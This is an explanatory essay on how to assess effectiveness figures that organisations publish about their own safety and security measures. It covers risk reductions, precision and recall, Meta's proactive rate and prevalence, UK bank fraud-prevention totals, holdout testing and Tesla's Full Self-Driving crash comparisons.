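# How to weigh the effectiveness figures organisations report for their own security and safety measures

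## What an effectiveness figure claims

Banks screen payments for fraud, social media platforms take down abusive posts, carmakers fit automatic emergency brakes, and AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with crimes. Many of these organisations publish numbers on how well these measures work. A deployer is an organisation that runs a protective measure and reports on how well it works. An effectiveness figure is any published number offered as evidence that a measure works.

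Microsoft's claim that a second login step blocks 99.9% of attacks on accounts is a famous one. Percentages look alike on the page, but effectiveness figures come out of at least five different calculations:

- Counts of blocked attempts. An antivirus program on 50 home users' laptops detected 380 suspicious files in four months, in a field study by Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018), in *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*.
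- The share caught. A payment filter that stops 900 of every 1,000 fraudulent payments catches 90% of them.
- Change over time. One type of programming error, the use-after-free, made up about half of the memory-safety flaws that Microsoft patched in 2015 and 15% in 2022, according to the think tank Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs*.
- Protected against unprotected groups. SurfRight, a maker of security software, found infections on 32% of the computers that had protection and on 46% of those that had none.
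- Results of staged tests. Researchers invented four companies and judged that Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme of basic security controls, would fully or partly deal with 98.5% of the real software flaws that affected them, a result that Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, discuss mainly as a warning.

Readers of an effectiveness figure want to know how much harm the measure prevented, which is the harm that would have happened without it minus the harm that did happen. Only the second quantity can be observed, so the first has to be estimated. The Atlantic Council gives an example where the conclusion depends on that estimate. The US government and its partners had stepped up operations against ransomware gangs, who lock up victims' data and demand payment, yet ransomware attacks appeared to nearly triple in Microsoft's measurements. That rise doesn't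 settle whether the operations worked. Attacks might have quadrupled without them, or the gangs might have replaced what they lost and moved on to softer targets, and without better data nobody can tell which.

None of the figures in the list directly measures prevented harm. Removing repeat detections of the same file on the same laptop cuts the 380 files to 95, and nobody knows how many of those would have done damage. As use-after-free errors declined at Microsoft, almost every other kind of memory-safety flaw increased, and the data cover discovered flaws, which may not be the ones attackers used. SurfRight's customers may have run the scan because they already suspected an infection. The 98.5% depends on a random draw of flaws and on the assumption that firms install patches promptly, but attackers choose their flaws, and only about 5% of known flaws are ever used in an attack.

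A measure can also score well on its own metric while harm increases. The US standards institute NIST once advised complex passwords and frequent resets. People responded by rotating through similar passwords, and attackers built dictionaries of predictable variants, such as passwords ending in "123!". An organisation could have reported full compliance with the advice while its accounts became easier to break into. The Atlantic Council therefore wants policymakers to track harm (money lost, injuries, systems out of action, stolen information) and treat adoption rates as secondary.

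### Relative and absolute reductions

The usual way to put prevented harm into one number is the relative risk reduction:

relative risk reduction = 1 − (rate of harm with the measure ÷ rate of harm without it)

Suppose thieves break into 10 of every 1,000 unprotected accounts in a year, and 2 of every 1,000 protected ones. The relative risk reduction is 1 − 2/10, or 80%. The absolute risk reduction is the difference between the two rates, 8 in 1,000 a year, or 0.8 percentage points. Medical researchers also use its inverse, the number needed to treat, which here is 1 ÷ 0.008 = 125, so protecting 125 accounts for a year prevents one break-in on average.

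If break-ins were a thousand times rarer, at 10 per million accounts without protection and 2 per million with it, the relative reduction would still be 80%. But preventing one break-in would require protecting 125,000 accounts instead of 125.

Doctors have long argued about relative and absolute risk reductions. *Clinical trial methods for family medicine and primary care* describes a study of statins in which 7.9% of the control group had a heart attack within five years, against 5.5% of the patients on the drug. That is a relative reduction of 30% and an absolute reduction of 2.4 percentage points, and doctors and patients are much more likely to be impressed by the 30%. The CONSORT guidelines for reporting randomised trials recommend giving both, but according to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, only 8% to 20% of trials do.

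*Relative risk reduction is not enough* (Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo, 2026) acknowledges one advantage of the relative figure, which is that it usually carries over from one population to another better than the absolute figure does. A doctor can apply the relative effect from a trial to a patient's baseline risk (the risk without treatment) and get a sensible estimate of that patient's benefit. Relative figures carry over less reliably in security, because the relative effect itself depends on who is attacking. A study of Google accounts found that device-based login checks stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords), but only 76% of targeted attacks.

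Readers also need absolute numbers to weigh a measure's benefit against its harm. In a trial of aspirin for people with diabetes, which Zaitoon and colleagues cite, the drug cut serious vascular events by 1.1 percentage points and raised major bleeding by 0.9 percentage points. For a security filter, the harm is usually a false alarm.

### Recall, precision and false positives

Say a bank handles 100,000 payments in a week, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and runs a filter over the lot. The counts are invented.

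| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest payments | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of all harmful events that a measure catches, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged events that are harmful, here 900 of 2,880, or 31%. The 1,980 honest payments that the filter stopped are false positives, and they make up 2% of all honest payments. So the bank could truthfully advertise that it catches 90% of fraud and stops only 2% of honest payments, even though more than two in three of the payments it stops are honest.

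Accuracy, the share of all payments that the filter classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. This filter's accuracy is 97.9%, lower than the 99% a filter would achieve by never flagging anything.

Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of all activity that is harmful. If only 100 of the 100,000 payments were fraudulent, the same filter, with the same recall and 2% error rate on honest payments, would flag 90 frauds and 1,998 honest payments, and its precision would drop to about 4%. On a test set that was half fraud, its precision would be about 98%.

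Recall has a different weakness, because calculating it requires a count of the 100 frauds that got through, and a deployer doesn't automatically see those. In the antivirus study, the researchers inspected the laptops each month with a battery of diagnostic tools and found 20 threats that the program had missed, on 10 machines. With the 95 detections, that makes a recall of about 83%, or 92% excluding the 12 misses that were unwanted software and not clearly malicious. Months after the study ended, Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues ran the 19 missed files they had captured through the same antivirus program again, and it still flagged none of them. Anyone working only from the program's own logs would have found no misses.

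### What deployers know and what they have at stake

Deployers' figures are hard to do without because only the bank sees every payment, including the ones it refused, and only the platform sees every login. Deployers also need decent numbers for their own decisions, since a bank that overrates its filter pays for the fraud that gets through. An earlier review limited to academic studies concluded that existing evidence couldn't settle which security measures reduce harm. Woods and Seymour made more progress, partly because they included company reports; 11 of their 18 studies came from industry.

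Companies have reasons to be selective about the effectiveness figures they publish. Some sell the measure they are reporting on, and a vendor is unlikely to release a study that finds its own product ineffective. The published figures as a set therefore lean towards success, even if each one is accurate. None of the industry reports went through conventional peer review, and companies' internal reviewers probably look harder for legal and reputational problems than for bad statistics. Liability can also keep findings from being published, for instance when a company fears a defamation suit for writing that someone else's product is insecure.

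Companies that answer to a regulator don't necessarily volunteer more information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to report serious cyber incidents, but only seven of the nearly 200 reports available when the Atlantic Council counted gave a cost for the damage.

Woods and Seymour take some comfort from the direction of their results. The evidence favours prompt patching and closing needless entry points, which an IT team can do itself, over products that a vendor could sell. That is a fair point and somewhat reassuring. Both list Coalition, a cyber insurer, among their affiliations. An insurer has a commercial stake in the subject, but it also loses money when it gets the answer wrong.

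### The clinical-trial proposal

Medicine dealt with unreliable cures by adopting the randomised controlled trial, which assigns patients by chance to either the treatment or a comparison group without it. In 2009, Somayaji, Li and colleagues proposed in *Evaluating Security Products with Clinical Trials* that computer security do the same. They argued that published laboratory tests had stopped helping buyers because virtually every major antivirus product passed them.

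Their proposed trial would follow 1,000 home subscribers of one internet provider for three years. Households would be randomly assigned one of three unbranded antivirus programs or, in the control group, a dummy program that gave no protection. Because leaving people defenceless is hard to justify, the control group would have unobtrusive protection elsewhere, such as scans of their backups. If that proved inadequate, the trial would have to go without a control group. They estimated the cost at $10 million a year at worst, assuming one member of staff for every ten subjects, and suggested that a tenth of that might be enough.

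An obvious objection to trials of security products is that attackers adapt. Somayaji and colleagues reply that random assignment isolates the effect of one variable even in a messy setting, and that security products are updated too, so both sides adapt during a trial. They concede that past performance guarantees nothing, but argue that it is the only evidence available. Their reply addresses change over time better than it addresses scale. Few attackers would change their methods to reach several hundred trial households, but many more would if half the country installed the winning product. A trial could therefore overstate how well a measure would work once it became popular.

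Two other difficulties have less to do with clever opponents. First, serious events are rare. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, estimates that for an attack that hits one user in a million each year, a study would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to find a significant difference. For a measure that halves that risk, a standard sample-size calculation gives about 47 million user-years in each group (at 5% significance and 80% power). Second, failures can go unseen, because a thief who copies data leaves the original in place. Attackers got malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' Orion software in late March 2020, and nobody discovered the spying campaign until December.

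Trials of this kind remain scarce, and none of the 18 studies that Woods and Seymour collected was one. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes the fullest recent example. Over eight months, UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. Those who clicked on the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, a bare error message. The odds of failing a test were 9.5% lower in the training groups than in the control group, and the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower.

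The choice of bait affected click rates far more than the training did. In the control group, 1.6% of recipients clicked on a fake password notice and 31% clicked on a fake vacation policy. A company with no control group could have reported a large improvement just by sending the vacation policy first and the password notice later. Clicks on harmless emails are also only a proxy for harm.

### Claims that no evidence could refute

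Herley's main argument, which concerns logic more than sample sizes, is that a claim that a security measure is necessary can't be refuted. To refute the claim that anyone who doesn't do X isn't secure, someone would have to find a system that is secure without X. But "secure" here means that nothing bad will happen in the future, which no observation can establish. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the claim that a stronger password is necessary, since somebody might guess his tomorrow.

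A single successful attack on a system that has a measure disproves the claim that the measure is sufficient. As a result, new information can justify adding a measure, but nothing can justify dropping one, so the rules pile up. Someone who followed the usual advice and kept a separate strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of pi.

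Weakening the claim to "security is better if you do X" doesn't make it much easier to disprove. If people who do X and people who don't fare equally well, a defender of X can still say that it only matters in an emergency, like a lifeboat, that attackers have an easier way in for the moment, or that the attack is too rare for the study to pick up. Any of these may be true in a given case. Herley concludes that nobody gets any feedback on whether such measures work, not that they are worthless.

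His remedy is for whoever makes the claim to state the conditions under which X ought to make a visible difference, so that equal outcomes under those conditions would count against it. "Changing passwords regularly improves security" states no such conditions. A testable version would be "Over the next year, among accounts whose passwords leak, thieves will get into fewer of those whose owners change them monthly", and a deployer who published a figure for that would risk being wrong.

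## What was counted and what was missed

Readers of a percentage can easily assume a larger denominator than the organisation used. "We catch 97% of hate speech" and "we found 97% of the hate speech we removed before anyone reported it" sound alike, but a company could truthfully make the second claim while leaving nearly all hate speech online. The first check on any effectiveness figure is therefore to write it out as a fraction. The second is to ask about harmful events that nobody detected, because those usually appear in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

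### Meta's proactive rate

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a "proactive rate" for most kinds of content it bans. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines this as the number of pieces of content the company found and acted on before any user reported them, divided by the total number it acted on.

Suppose people put up 1,000 hateful posts in a week and the company removes 50 of them. Its software found 48 and users reported the other two. The proactive rate is 48 ÷ 50, or 96%. Recall is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%. The proactive rate leaves out the 950 posts that stayed up, so it would still be 96% if there were 95,000 of them.

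Meta's real figures in 2021 were similar. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) put the proactive rate for hate speech at over 97%, up from 23.6% when the company began publishing it. Guy Rosen, the company's vice-president of integrity, was responding to Frances Haugen, a former employee who had copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and whose lawyers had filed complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes an internal document from those filings, which said Facebook was deleting less than 5% of the hate speech posted and called even that "an optimistic estimate". Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes more of the passage, which reports that earlier and more rigorous estimates were closer to 3%, and that the share for posts inciting violence was about 0.6%.

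The leaked estimates need the same check as the published rate, and they don't all use the same denominator. The document in the complaint refers to hate speech posted. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reading of the documents, reports that automated systems removed posts that generated 3% to 5% of the *views* of hate speech. These figures could differ widely, since one viral post can collect more views than thousands of obscure ones. Kissane also concedes that the excerpts were selected to contradict the company's public statements. Still, several teams made estimates in different years and all were 5% or below, so the order of magnitude is probably right.

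Careful people misread the proactive rate. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the US Senate that the company's systems flagged 99% of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content "that we take down" before any person saw it. The next day he left out that qualification and told a House committee that the systems could take down 99% of such content. Kissane also found that Fast Company, Ars Technica and Bloomberg made the same mistake in 2020 when they reported that Facebook caught about 95% of hate speech.

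The proactive rate also rises when a company gets worse at handling complaints. Suppose that, of the 1,000 hateful posts in the earlier example, the company once had enough reviewers to remove 50 after user reports, on top of the 48 its software found. Its proactive rate was 48 ÷ 98, or 49%, and its recall was 9.8%. If it then cuts reviewers and acts on only two reports, its published rate nearly doubles, to 96%, even though the software is no better and the company removes about half as much hate speech. Something like this seems to have happened at Facebook. According to the documents that Fox Business describes, Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on hate speech complaints in about 2019 and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which inflated the apparent success of its software.

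Counting rules also affect the rate. If a user reports a whole Page and a reviewer then finds a banned post on it, Meta counts that post as one it found itself. Until 2023 the company treated the comments under a reported post as reported by users. When it stopped doing so, the proactive rate went up for several kinds of content, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, although no detection system had changed. Meta also warns that the rate can rise during a spam attack and fall afterwards, for example if attackers post the same malicious link ten million times and the software recognises it.

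### Prevalence

Rosen agreed that the proactive rate doesn't show what the company misses, but argued that counting deletions was also the wrong way to judge Facebook. When its software flags a post with too little confidence to delete it, Facebook shows the post to fewer people. The bar for automatic deletion is high because a lower one would also remove posts by people describing hate speech they had suffered, or condemning it. He considered prevalence the measure that matters, which Meta defines as the share of all content views that are of rule-breaking content. For hate speech it was 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000, and had fallen by almost half over three quarters.

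That is a good answer to the 3% to 5% estimates. A hateful post that stays up but that Facebook shows to almost nobody counts as a complete failure if you measure deletions, though it does much less damage than one that goes viral. But prevalence measures the harm that remains, not the share that Facebook prevented. A platform whose users rarely post hate speech could have a prevalence of 0.05% with no filter.

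To measure prevalence, Meta samples content views and has people label each item. A post seen a million times is therefore a million times more likely to come up than a post seen once. Facebook (2019) compares this with testing the air for pollutants, and points out that the sample picks up harmful posts regardless of why people saw them, including posts that nobody detected or reported. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), at least two people label every item and a third breaks ties.

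The samples have to be large because violations are rare. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a simple random sample of 10,000 views would contain about five of hate speech, and finding exactly five would be consistent with a true figure of roughly 2 to 12 per 10,000. Estimating the prevalence to within a tenth of its true value would take about 770,000 labelled views. Platforms can reduce this number by sampling more heavily where they expect violations and then correcting for it in the calculation. For the rarest categories, such as terrorism, Meta publishes only an upper limit, such as "at most 0.05%".

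Prevalence has its own weaknesses, but it is a much better measure than the proactive rate. Few platforms publish it. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) lists three that do: Facebook, YouTube and Snap.

An average doesn't show how exposure to harm is spread among users. A prevalence of 0.05% could mean that every user sees five hateful posts in 10,000, or that a tenth of users see fifty and everyone else sees none. When Facebook first published its figure for hate speech, 10 to 11 views in 10,000, the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, objected that the site's algorithms could feed more hate speech to people already looking for it. The group also calculated that even this small rate could amount to 10 billion views a week (Fortune, 2020). Facebook replied that nobody should use the number to draw conclusions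 about the average user's experience, which is fair and supports the group's objection.

Meta writes the rules its reviewers use to label posts. In 2025 it loosened its hate speech policy to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, and its removals for hateful content then dropped sharply, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported a jump in racist and gendered abuse since the changes. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). These claims can both be true, because posts banned only under the old rules no longer count as hate speech, so prevalence can stay level while people see more of them.

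Changes in how reviewers label content can change reported prevalence even when the rules stay the same. On Instagram, the reported prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work. Meta also said it had begun using AI tools to help measure prevalence. Because it uses AI to remove content too, measured prevalence would be too low if both systems missed the same posts. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked Meta's calculations for the end of 2021 but gave no opinion on whether reviewers had labelled the content correctly.

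### What Meta publishes in 2026

For hateful conduct, Meta still publishes prevalence, the amount of content it acted on, the proactive rate, and the number of appeals and restored posts. These figures aren't enough to calculate recall, the share of hate speech that Meta caught. In the last quarter of 2021, for example, Facebook acted on 17.4 million pieces of hate speech, and prevalence was 0.02% to 0.03% of views. Because the first figure is a count of posts and the second is a share of views, calculating recall would also require either the number of hateful posts that stayed up or the number of views the 17.4 million would have had if left up.

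Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) now also estimates precision, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one removal in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Meta has also given a much more flattering figure, saying that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content people produced in a quarter of 2025. Both figures concern wrongful removals, but the first is a share of all removals and the second is a share of everything people posted. At 200 billion posts, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals.

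Overall precision can also hide low precision in one category. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume*, Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter and on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. If 300 million spam removals had a precision of 92% and 8 million violence removals had a precision of 50%, overall precision would still be 91%. Meta avoids this problem when it counts wrongful removals by estimating precision separately for each category and adding up the mistakes.

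Meta has started to publish figures on scams, beginning with the 159 million scam ads it removed in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% is another proactive rate, and it doesn't measure how many scam ads people saw.

### Fraud that banks prevented

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, states that the industry prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. Unauthorised fraud is theft in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment, for instance with stolen card details.

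The 70p is £1.68 billion divided by itself plus the £703 million that thieves stole. Unlike the proactive rate, this fraction includes the failures, which banks can count fairly well because customers usually complain when money disappears. Break-ins to online accounts are harder to count, since the owner may never notice. The £1.68 billion, which appears on both the top and the bottom of the fraction, is the doubtful part. The table gives UK Finance's figures by channel, with the share prevented calculated the same way.

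| 2025 | Prevented | Change on 2024 | Stolen | Change on 2024 | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | £1.33bn | +12% | £594.9m | 0% | 69% |
| Cheques | £107.4m | +100% | £4.1m | −49% | 96% |
| Remote banking (online, phone and mobile) | £240.2m | −10% | £104.4m | −27% | 70% |
| All unauthorised fraud | £1.68bn | +11% | £703.4m | −5% | 70% |

A prevented total depends on how much criminals try to steal as well as on how well the banks stop them, so it can't be used to rank one year above another. In remote banking, the prevented total fell even though the banks did better, with losses down 27% and the share prevented up from 65% to 70%. On cards, the prevented total rose by 12% while losses stayed flat. UK Finance interprets the 11% overall rise as a sign of more attacks.

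Three counting practices can inflate any total of this kind. UK Finance's members report figures using agreed definitions, and how much each practice affects the £1.68 billion depends on what those definitions allow.

- **Repeated attempts.** A thief has the details of a card with £1,000 left on it and tries to buy an £800 phone from five shops. The bank declines all five payments. Added up, that is £4,000 of prevented fraud on a card that could have lost £1,000 at most.
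- **Full-value counting.** Adding up the face value of blocked payments assumes that each would have gone through and that the thief would have kept the money. But a shop might have refused the order or the cardholder might have raised the alarm in time for the bank to get the money back.
- **Wrongly blocked customers.** A bank that counts every payment its filter stops will include honest ones. The invented filter in the table of 100,000 payments stopped 2,880, of which 900 were fraudulent. If every payment was for £100, the bank could report £288,000 of prevented fraud when the true amount was £90,000.

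The published figures give no way to correct for repeats and honest payments. UK Finance counts a case only where somebody lost money, so its 3.81 million cases of unauthorised fraud do not show how many attempts make up the £1.68 billion. As a rough test, if half of the £1.68 billion consisted of repeats and honest payments, the banks would have prevented £840 million, or 54p in the pound.

The 70p also leaves out authorised fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending the money themselves. Victims lost £576 million that way in 2025, 19% more than the year before. UK Finance's foreword gives the 70p figure and then says that criminals still stole £1.28 billion, a total that covers both kinds of fraud. Adding that total to the £1.68 billion prevented gives £2.96 billion, which would mean banks stopped 57p in the pound. That figure is too low because it doesn't count the authorised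 fraud they stopped.

Prevented totals also change after publication. The total first published for 2024 was £1.45 billion, or 67p in the pound (TechRound, 2025). The 2026 edition implies about £1.51 billion for 2024. The 11% rise is measured from that revised figure, and would be 16% if measured from the original. UK Finance warns that it restates its data, so comparisons between years should use a single edition.

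### Removed accounts

Counts of closed accounts have no denominator. In the last quarter of 2021, Facebook disabled 1.7 billion fake accounts and found 99.9% of them before users reported them. It also estimated that 5% of its monthly active users were fake. With around 2.8 billion users, that is about 140 million fake accounts still active, even though Facebook had disabled twelve times as many that quarter. The 1.7 billion mostly reflects how easily people can create fake accounts in bulk. An AI company's count of accounts banned for misuse also leaves out how many it missed.

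Australia has banned social media accounts for under-16s since December 2025. A tally of closed accounts can't show how many children are still on the platforms, because one child may have had several accounts, some of them long abandoned, and may have opened another with a false date of birth. A survey can measure this directly and fairly easily by asking under-16s whether they still have an account, although some will not admit it. Comparing the result with a survey from before the ban gives better evidence of whether the rule works than the tally does.

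### Holdouts

When a bank blocks a payment, it loses the evidence that would show whether the payment was fraudulent. No victim complains, because the money never moved, and the bank's records show only that its filter flagged the payment. The remedy is a holdout, a small random share of cases that the deployer leaves unblocked to see how they turn out.

Suppose a bank's filter blocks 10,000 payments in a month. The bank picks 100 of them at random, lets them through, and waits for the cardholders to check their statements. Sixty turn out to be genuine and 40 fraudulent. So the filter's precision, the share of blocked payments that were fraud, is about 40%, or roughly 4,000 payments. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is wide, from about 31% to 50%, and halving it would take about 400 released payments.

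The holdout also gives an estimate in money. UK Finance puts the average loss in a case of card fraud at £158. If the 40 frauds cost that much each, the bank loses £6,320 on the 100 payments, which scales up to about £632,000 of prevented fraud across 10,000 payments. If the bank had added up the face value of everything it blocked, at the same average, it would have reported £1.58 million.

The bank has to choose its holdout at random, because staff who pick the payments that look safest to release will overestimate the share that are genuine. It should choose cards rather than single payments and let through all payments on a chosen card, so that a thief who would have tried five times counts once. Some cardholders will overlook a small theft, which makes the filter look less precise than it is. Capping the value of released payments limits losses, but the bank then learns nothing about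 large ones. A holdout of 1% doesn't show what would happen if the bank switched its filter off, since many more thieves would come.

A holdout costs the bank money, and some customers have to dispute a payment, but the bank learns that it is turning away about 6,000 honest payments a month. That seems worthwhile for card fraud, where British banks refund nearly all victims. A holdout isn't acceptable where the harm is grave and irreversible. A platform can't leave up a random 1% of child abuse images to measure its filter, and an AI company can't answer a random 1% of requests for help with a biological weapon.

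Deployers can ask people to judge a random sample of what a measure blocked, without releasing any of it. Meta estimates its precision this way, as Meta's *Precision* describes. Deployers can also run a new filter silently for a while beside the existing one and record what it would have blocked. People stay as protected as they were, and the deployer sees how those cases turn out.

Human review works well for posts, because any violation is usually visible in the post itself, but less well when the harm depends on who is asking. A question about a toxic chemical can look the same whether it comes from a student or a poisoner. A reviewer can therefore judge whether the filter followed its instructions, but often can't tell whether it prevented any harm.

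## What the result is compared with

A deployer can count every harmful event correctly and still publish a misleading figure, because a rate of harm means little without another rate, the baseline, to compare it with. The ideal baseline is the rate the same people would have had without the measure. Nobody can observe that rate, so deployers use a substitute. The second check on an effectiveness figure is to ask how the substitute differs from the ideal baseline, and whether the difference makes the measure look more effective than it is.

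Tesla is a useful example because it makes an unusually large safety claim and publishes enough of its method for outsiders to examine the claim in detail. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns while the driver watches the road and stays responsible for the car. In November 2025 Tesla advertised seven times fewer major collisions with FSD than for the average American car. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports that the headline figure a year later was nine times fewer.

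### How Tesla gets its number

Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the counts behind the version of the claim Tesla published in February 2026. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings.

| North America, except the last row | Miles driven | Major collisions | Miles per collision |
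|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD on | 4.4 billion | 830 | 5.3 million |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 35 billion | over 16,000 | 2.2 million |
| Teslas driven manually, without those features | 214 million | 250 | 855,000 |
| US average, all vehicles | 3.3 trillion | nearly 5 million | 660,000 |

The 5.3 million figure is about eight times 660,000. By July 2026 the FSD figure had risen to 5.5 million miles, while the manual driving figure was still 2.2 million, according to *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

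The US government doesn't publish the number in the last row, so Tesla estimates it by dividing the total miles Americans drive by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Federal sources don't separate highways from other roads in a way that matches Tesla's split. Tesla therefore calculates how the crash rate of its own manually driven cars differs between the two and applies the same proportions to the national average.

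Under this method, the separate highway and non-highway comparisons add no information about American drivers. In Tesla's November 2025 report, Teslas on highways went 8.9 million miles between major collisions with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on and 5 million when people drove them manually, compared with a US average of 1.5 million. FSD therefore looked 5.9 times better than the US average but only 1.8 times better than manual driving in a Tesla. The remaining factor of 3.3 is the gap between manually driven Teslas and the US average, and it is the same across all roads in the February table (2.2 million divided by 660,000). Every comparison with the US average is the gain from FSD within Tesla's fleet multiplied by roughly 3.3, a factor unrelated to FSD.

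### Different crashes and older cars

Most of the 3.3 probably comes from a difference in definitions. Tesla counts its own cars only when an airbag or similar device goes off. The national figure includes every vehicle in a tow-away crash, and many cars need a tow after crashes too mild to set off an airbag. The broader definition makes the average driver look worse, which favours Tesla.

The federal data also record airbag deployments, so a like-for-like comparison is possible. Reuters (2026) commissioned one from Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former statistician at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. At the time, Tesla claimed a factor of ten for FSD and its simpler highway system, Autopilot, combined. Counting only airbag crashes on both sides reduced the factor to about three. Two other researchers checked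 the calculation and agreed with it.

If a similar correction applies to the February figures, the average American vehicle has an airbag crash about once every 2 million miles. That is close to the 2.2 million miles for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, so the 3.3-fold advantage would nearly disappear. This calculation is rough, but the result is unflattering because a fairly new car should do comfortably better than the national average.

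Tesla says it chose the tow-away database because the alternatives fit worse. One consists mostly of crashes that damaged only property, and another covers only fatal crashes. That is a fair reason for the choice, but it doesn't explain why Tesla used all the crashes in the database instead of only those in which airbags deployed.

The age of the cars also inflates Tesla's figure. Reuters puts the average Tesla at 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle at 12.8. In the years between, most manufacturers added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring across their ranges, so part of the advantage Tesla attributes to FSD comes from progress that the whole industry made. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters. Tesla's own counts support this. Its manually driven cars with active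 safety features go 2.6 times further between major collisions than those without, a larger ratio than the 2.4 between FSD and manual driving.

The effects of mismatches like these multiply. In an invented example, a driver-assistance system does nothing, airbags go off in half of all tow-away crashes, and new cars crash half as often as the average car.

| Crashes per million miles | Tow-away | With airbags |
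|---|---|---|
| All cars | 4 | 2 |
| New cars | 2 | 1 |

The maker installs its useless system in new cars, counts airbag crashes, and gets 1 per million miles. It compares this with the tow-away rate for all cars, which is 4 per million miles. It can then advertise four times fewer crashes, or a 75% reduction, although comparing new cars with all cars and airbag crashes with tow-away crashes each contributes only a factor of two. If owners also use the system mainly on roads where crashes are a third less common, the rate falls to 0.67 and the maker can claim six times fewer crashes.

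Any errors in a figure of this kind carry over into estimates based on it. Tesla says FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year in the United States. Reuters explains that this estimate assumes every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, is replaced by a Tesla with FSD that is at least seven times safer than the original vehicle.

### Which crashes count as FSD crashes

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA requires carmakers to report a crash if a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of it. If FSD puts the car somewhere dangerous and the driver takes over in response but crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as one that happened under manual driving.

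This favours FSD, and even a few crashes can matter because the FSD group is much smaller than the manual one. Suppose 100 of the crashes in the February table happened between five and 30 seconds after the driver switched the system off. Counting them as FSD crashes would raise the FSD total from 830 to 930 and barely change the manual total, so FSD's advantage over manual driving would drop from 2.4 to 2.1. A 30-second window has the opposite fault, since it also counts crashes in which a driver switched off at an exit and was hit by somebody else half a minute later. NHTSA uses the longer window because it is looking for defects. Tesla could show how much the choice of window matters by publishing both counts.

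Tesla's count also depends on cars sending in data after a crash. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, writes that he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data because the impact destroyed the equipment. Government crash records don't depend on data from the car, so the missing crashes also favour Tesla in the comparison with the US average. They probably change the total number of airbag crashes very little, since fatal crashes are a small fraction of them, but they would matter far more for a fatality rate, which Tesla's report doesn't give.

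Some differences make Tesla look worse in the comparison. NHTSA estimates that Americans don't report 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage to the police. The federal baseline leaves out these crashes, but Tesla's sensors would detect many of them.

Critics also choose bad baselines. In *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, Gioino (2026) calculated that Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or about one every 57,000 miles, and compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers. But Tesla counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) in a fraction of a second. At least two of the 14 crashes were bumps at 1 or 2 mph while reversing, which the human figure would have left out. The robotaxis may well be worse than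 people, but a factor of four overstates the difference.

### When drivers switch the system on

Drivers decide when to use FSD, and they use it more where driving is easy. Research that Reuters cites found that people often avoid driver-assistance systems in complicated traffic where the technology feels unsafe. Koopman adds that FSD reportedly switches off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too. If humans drive the harder miles, their record will look worse even if FSD does nothing to improve safety.

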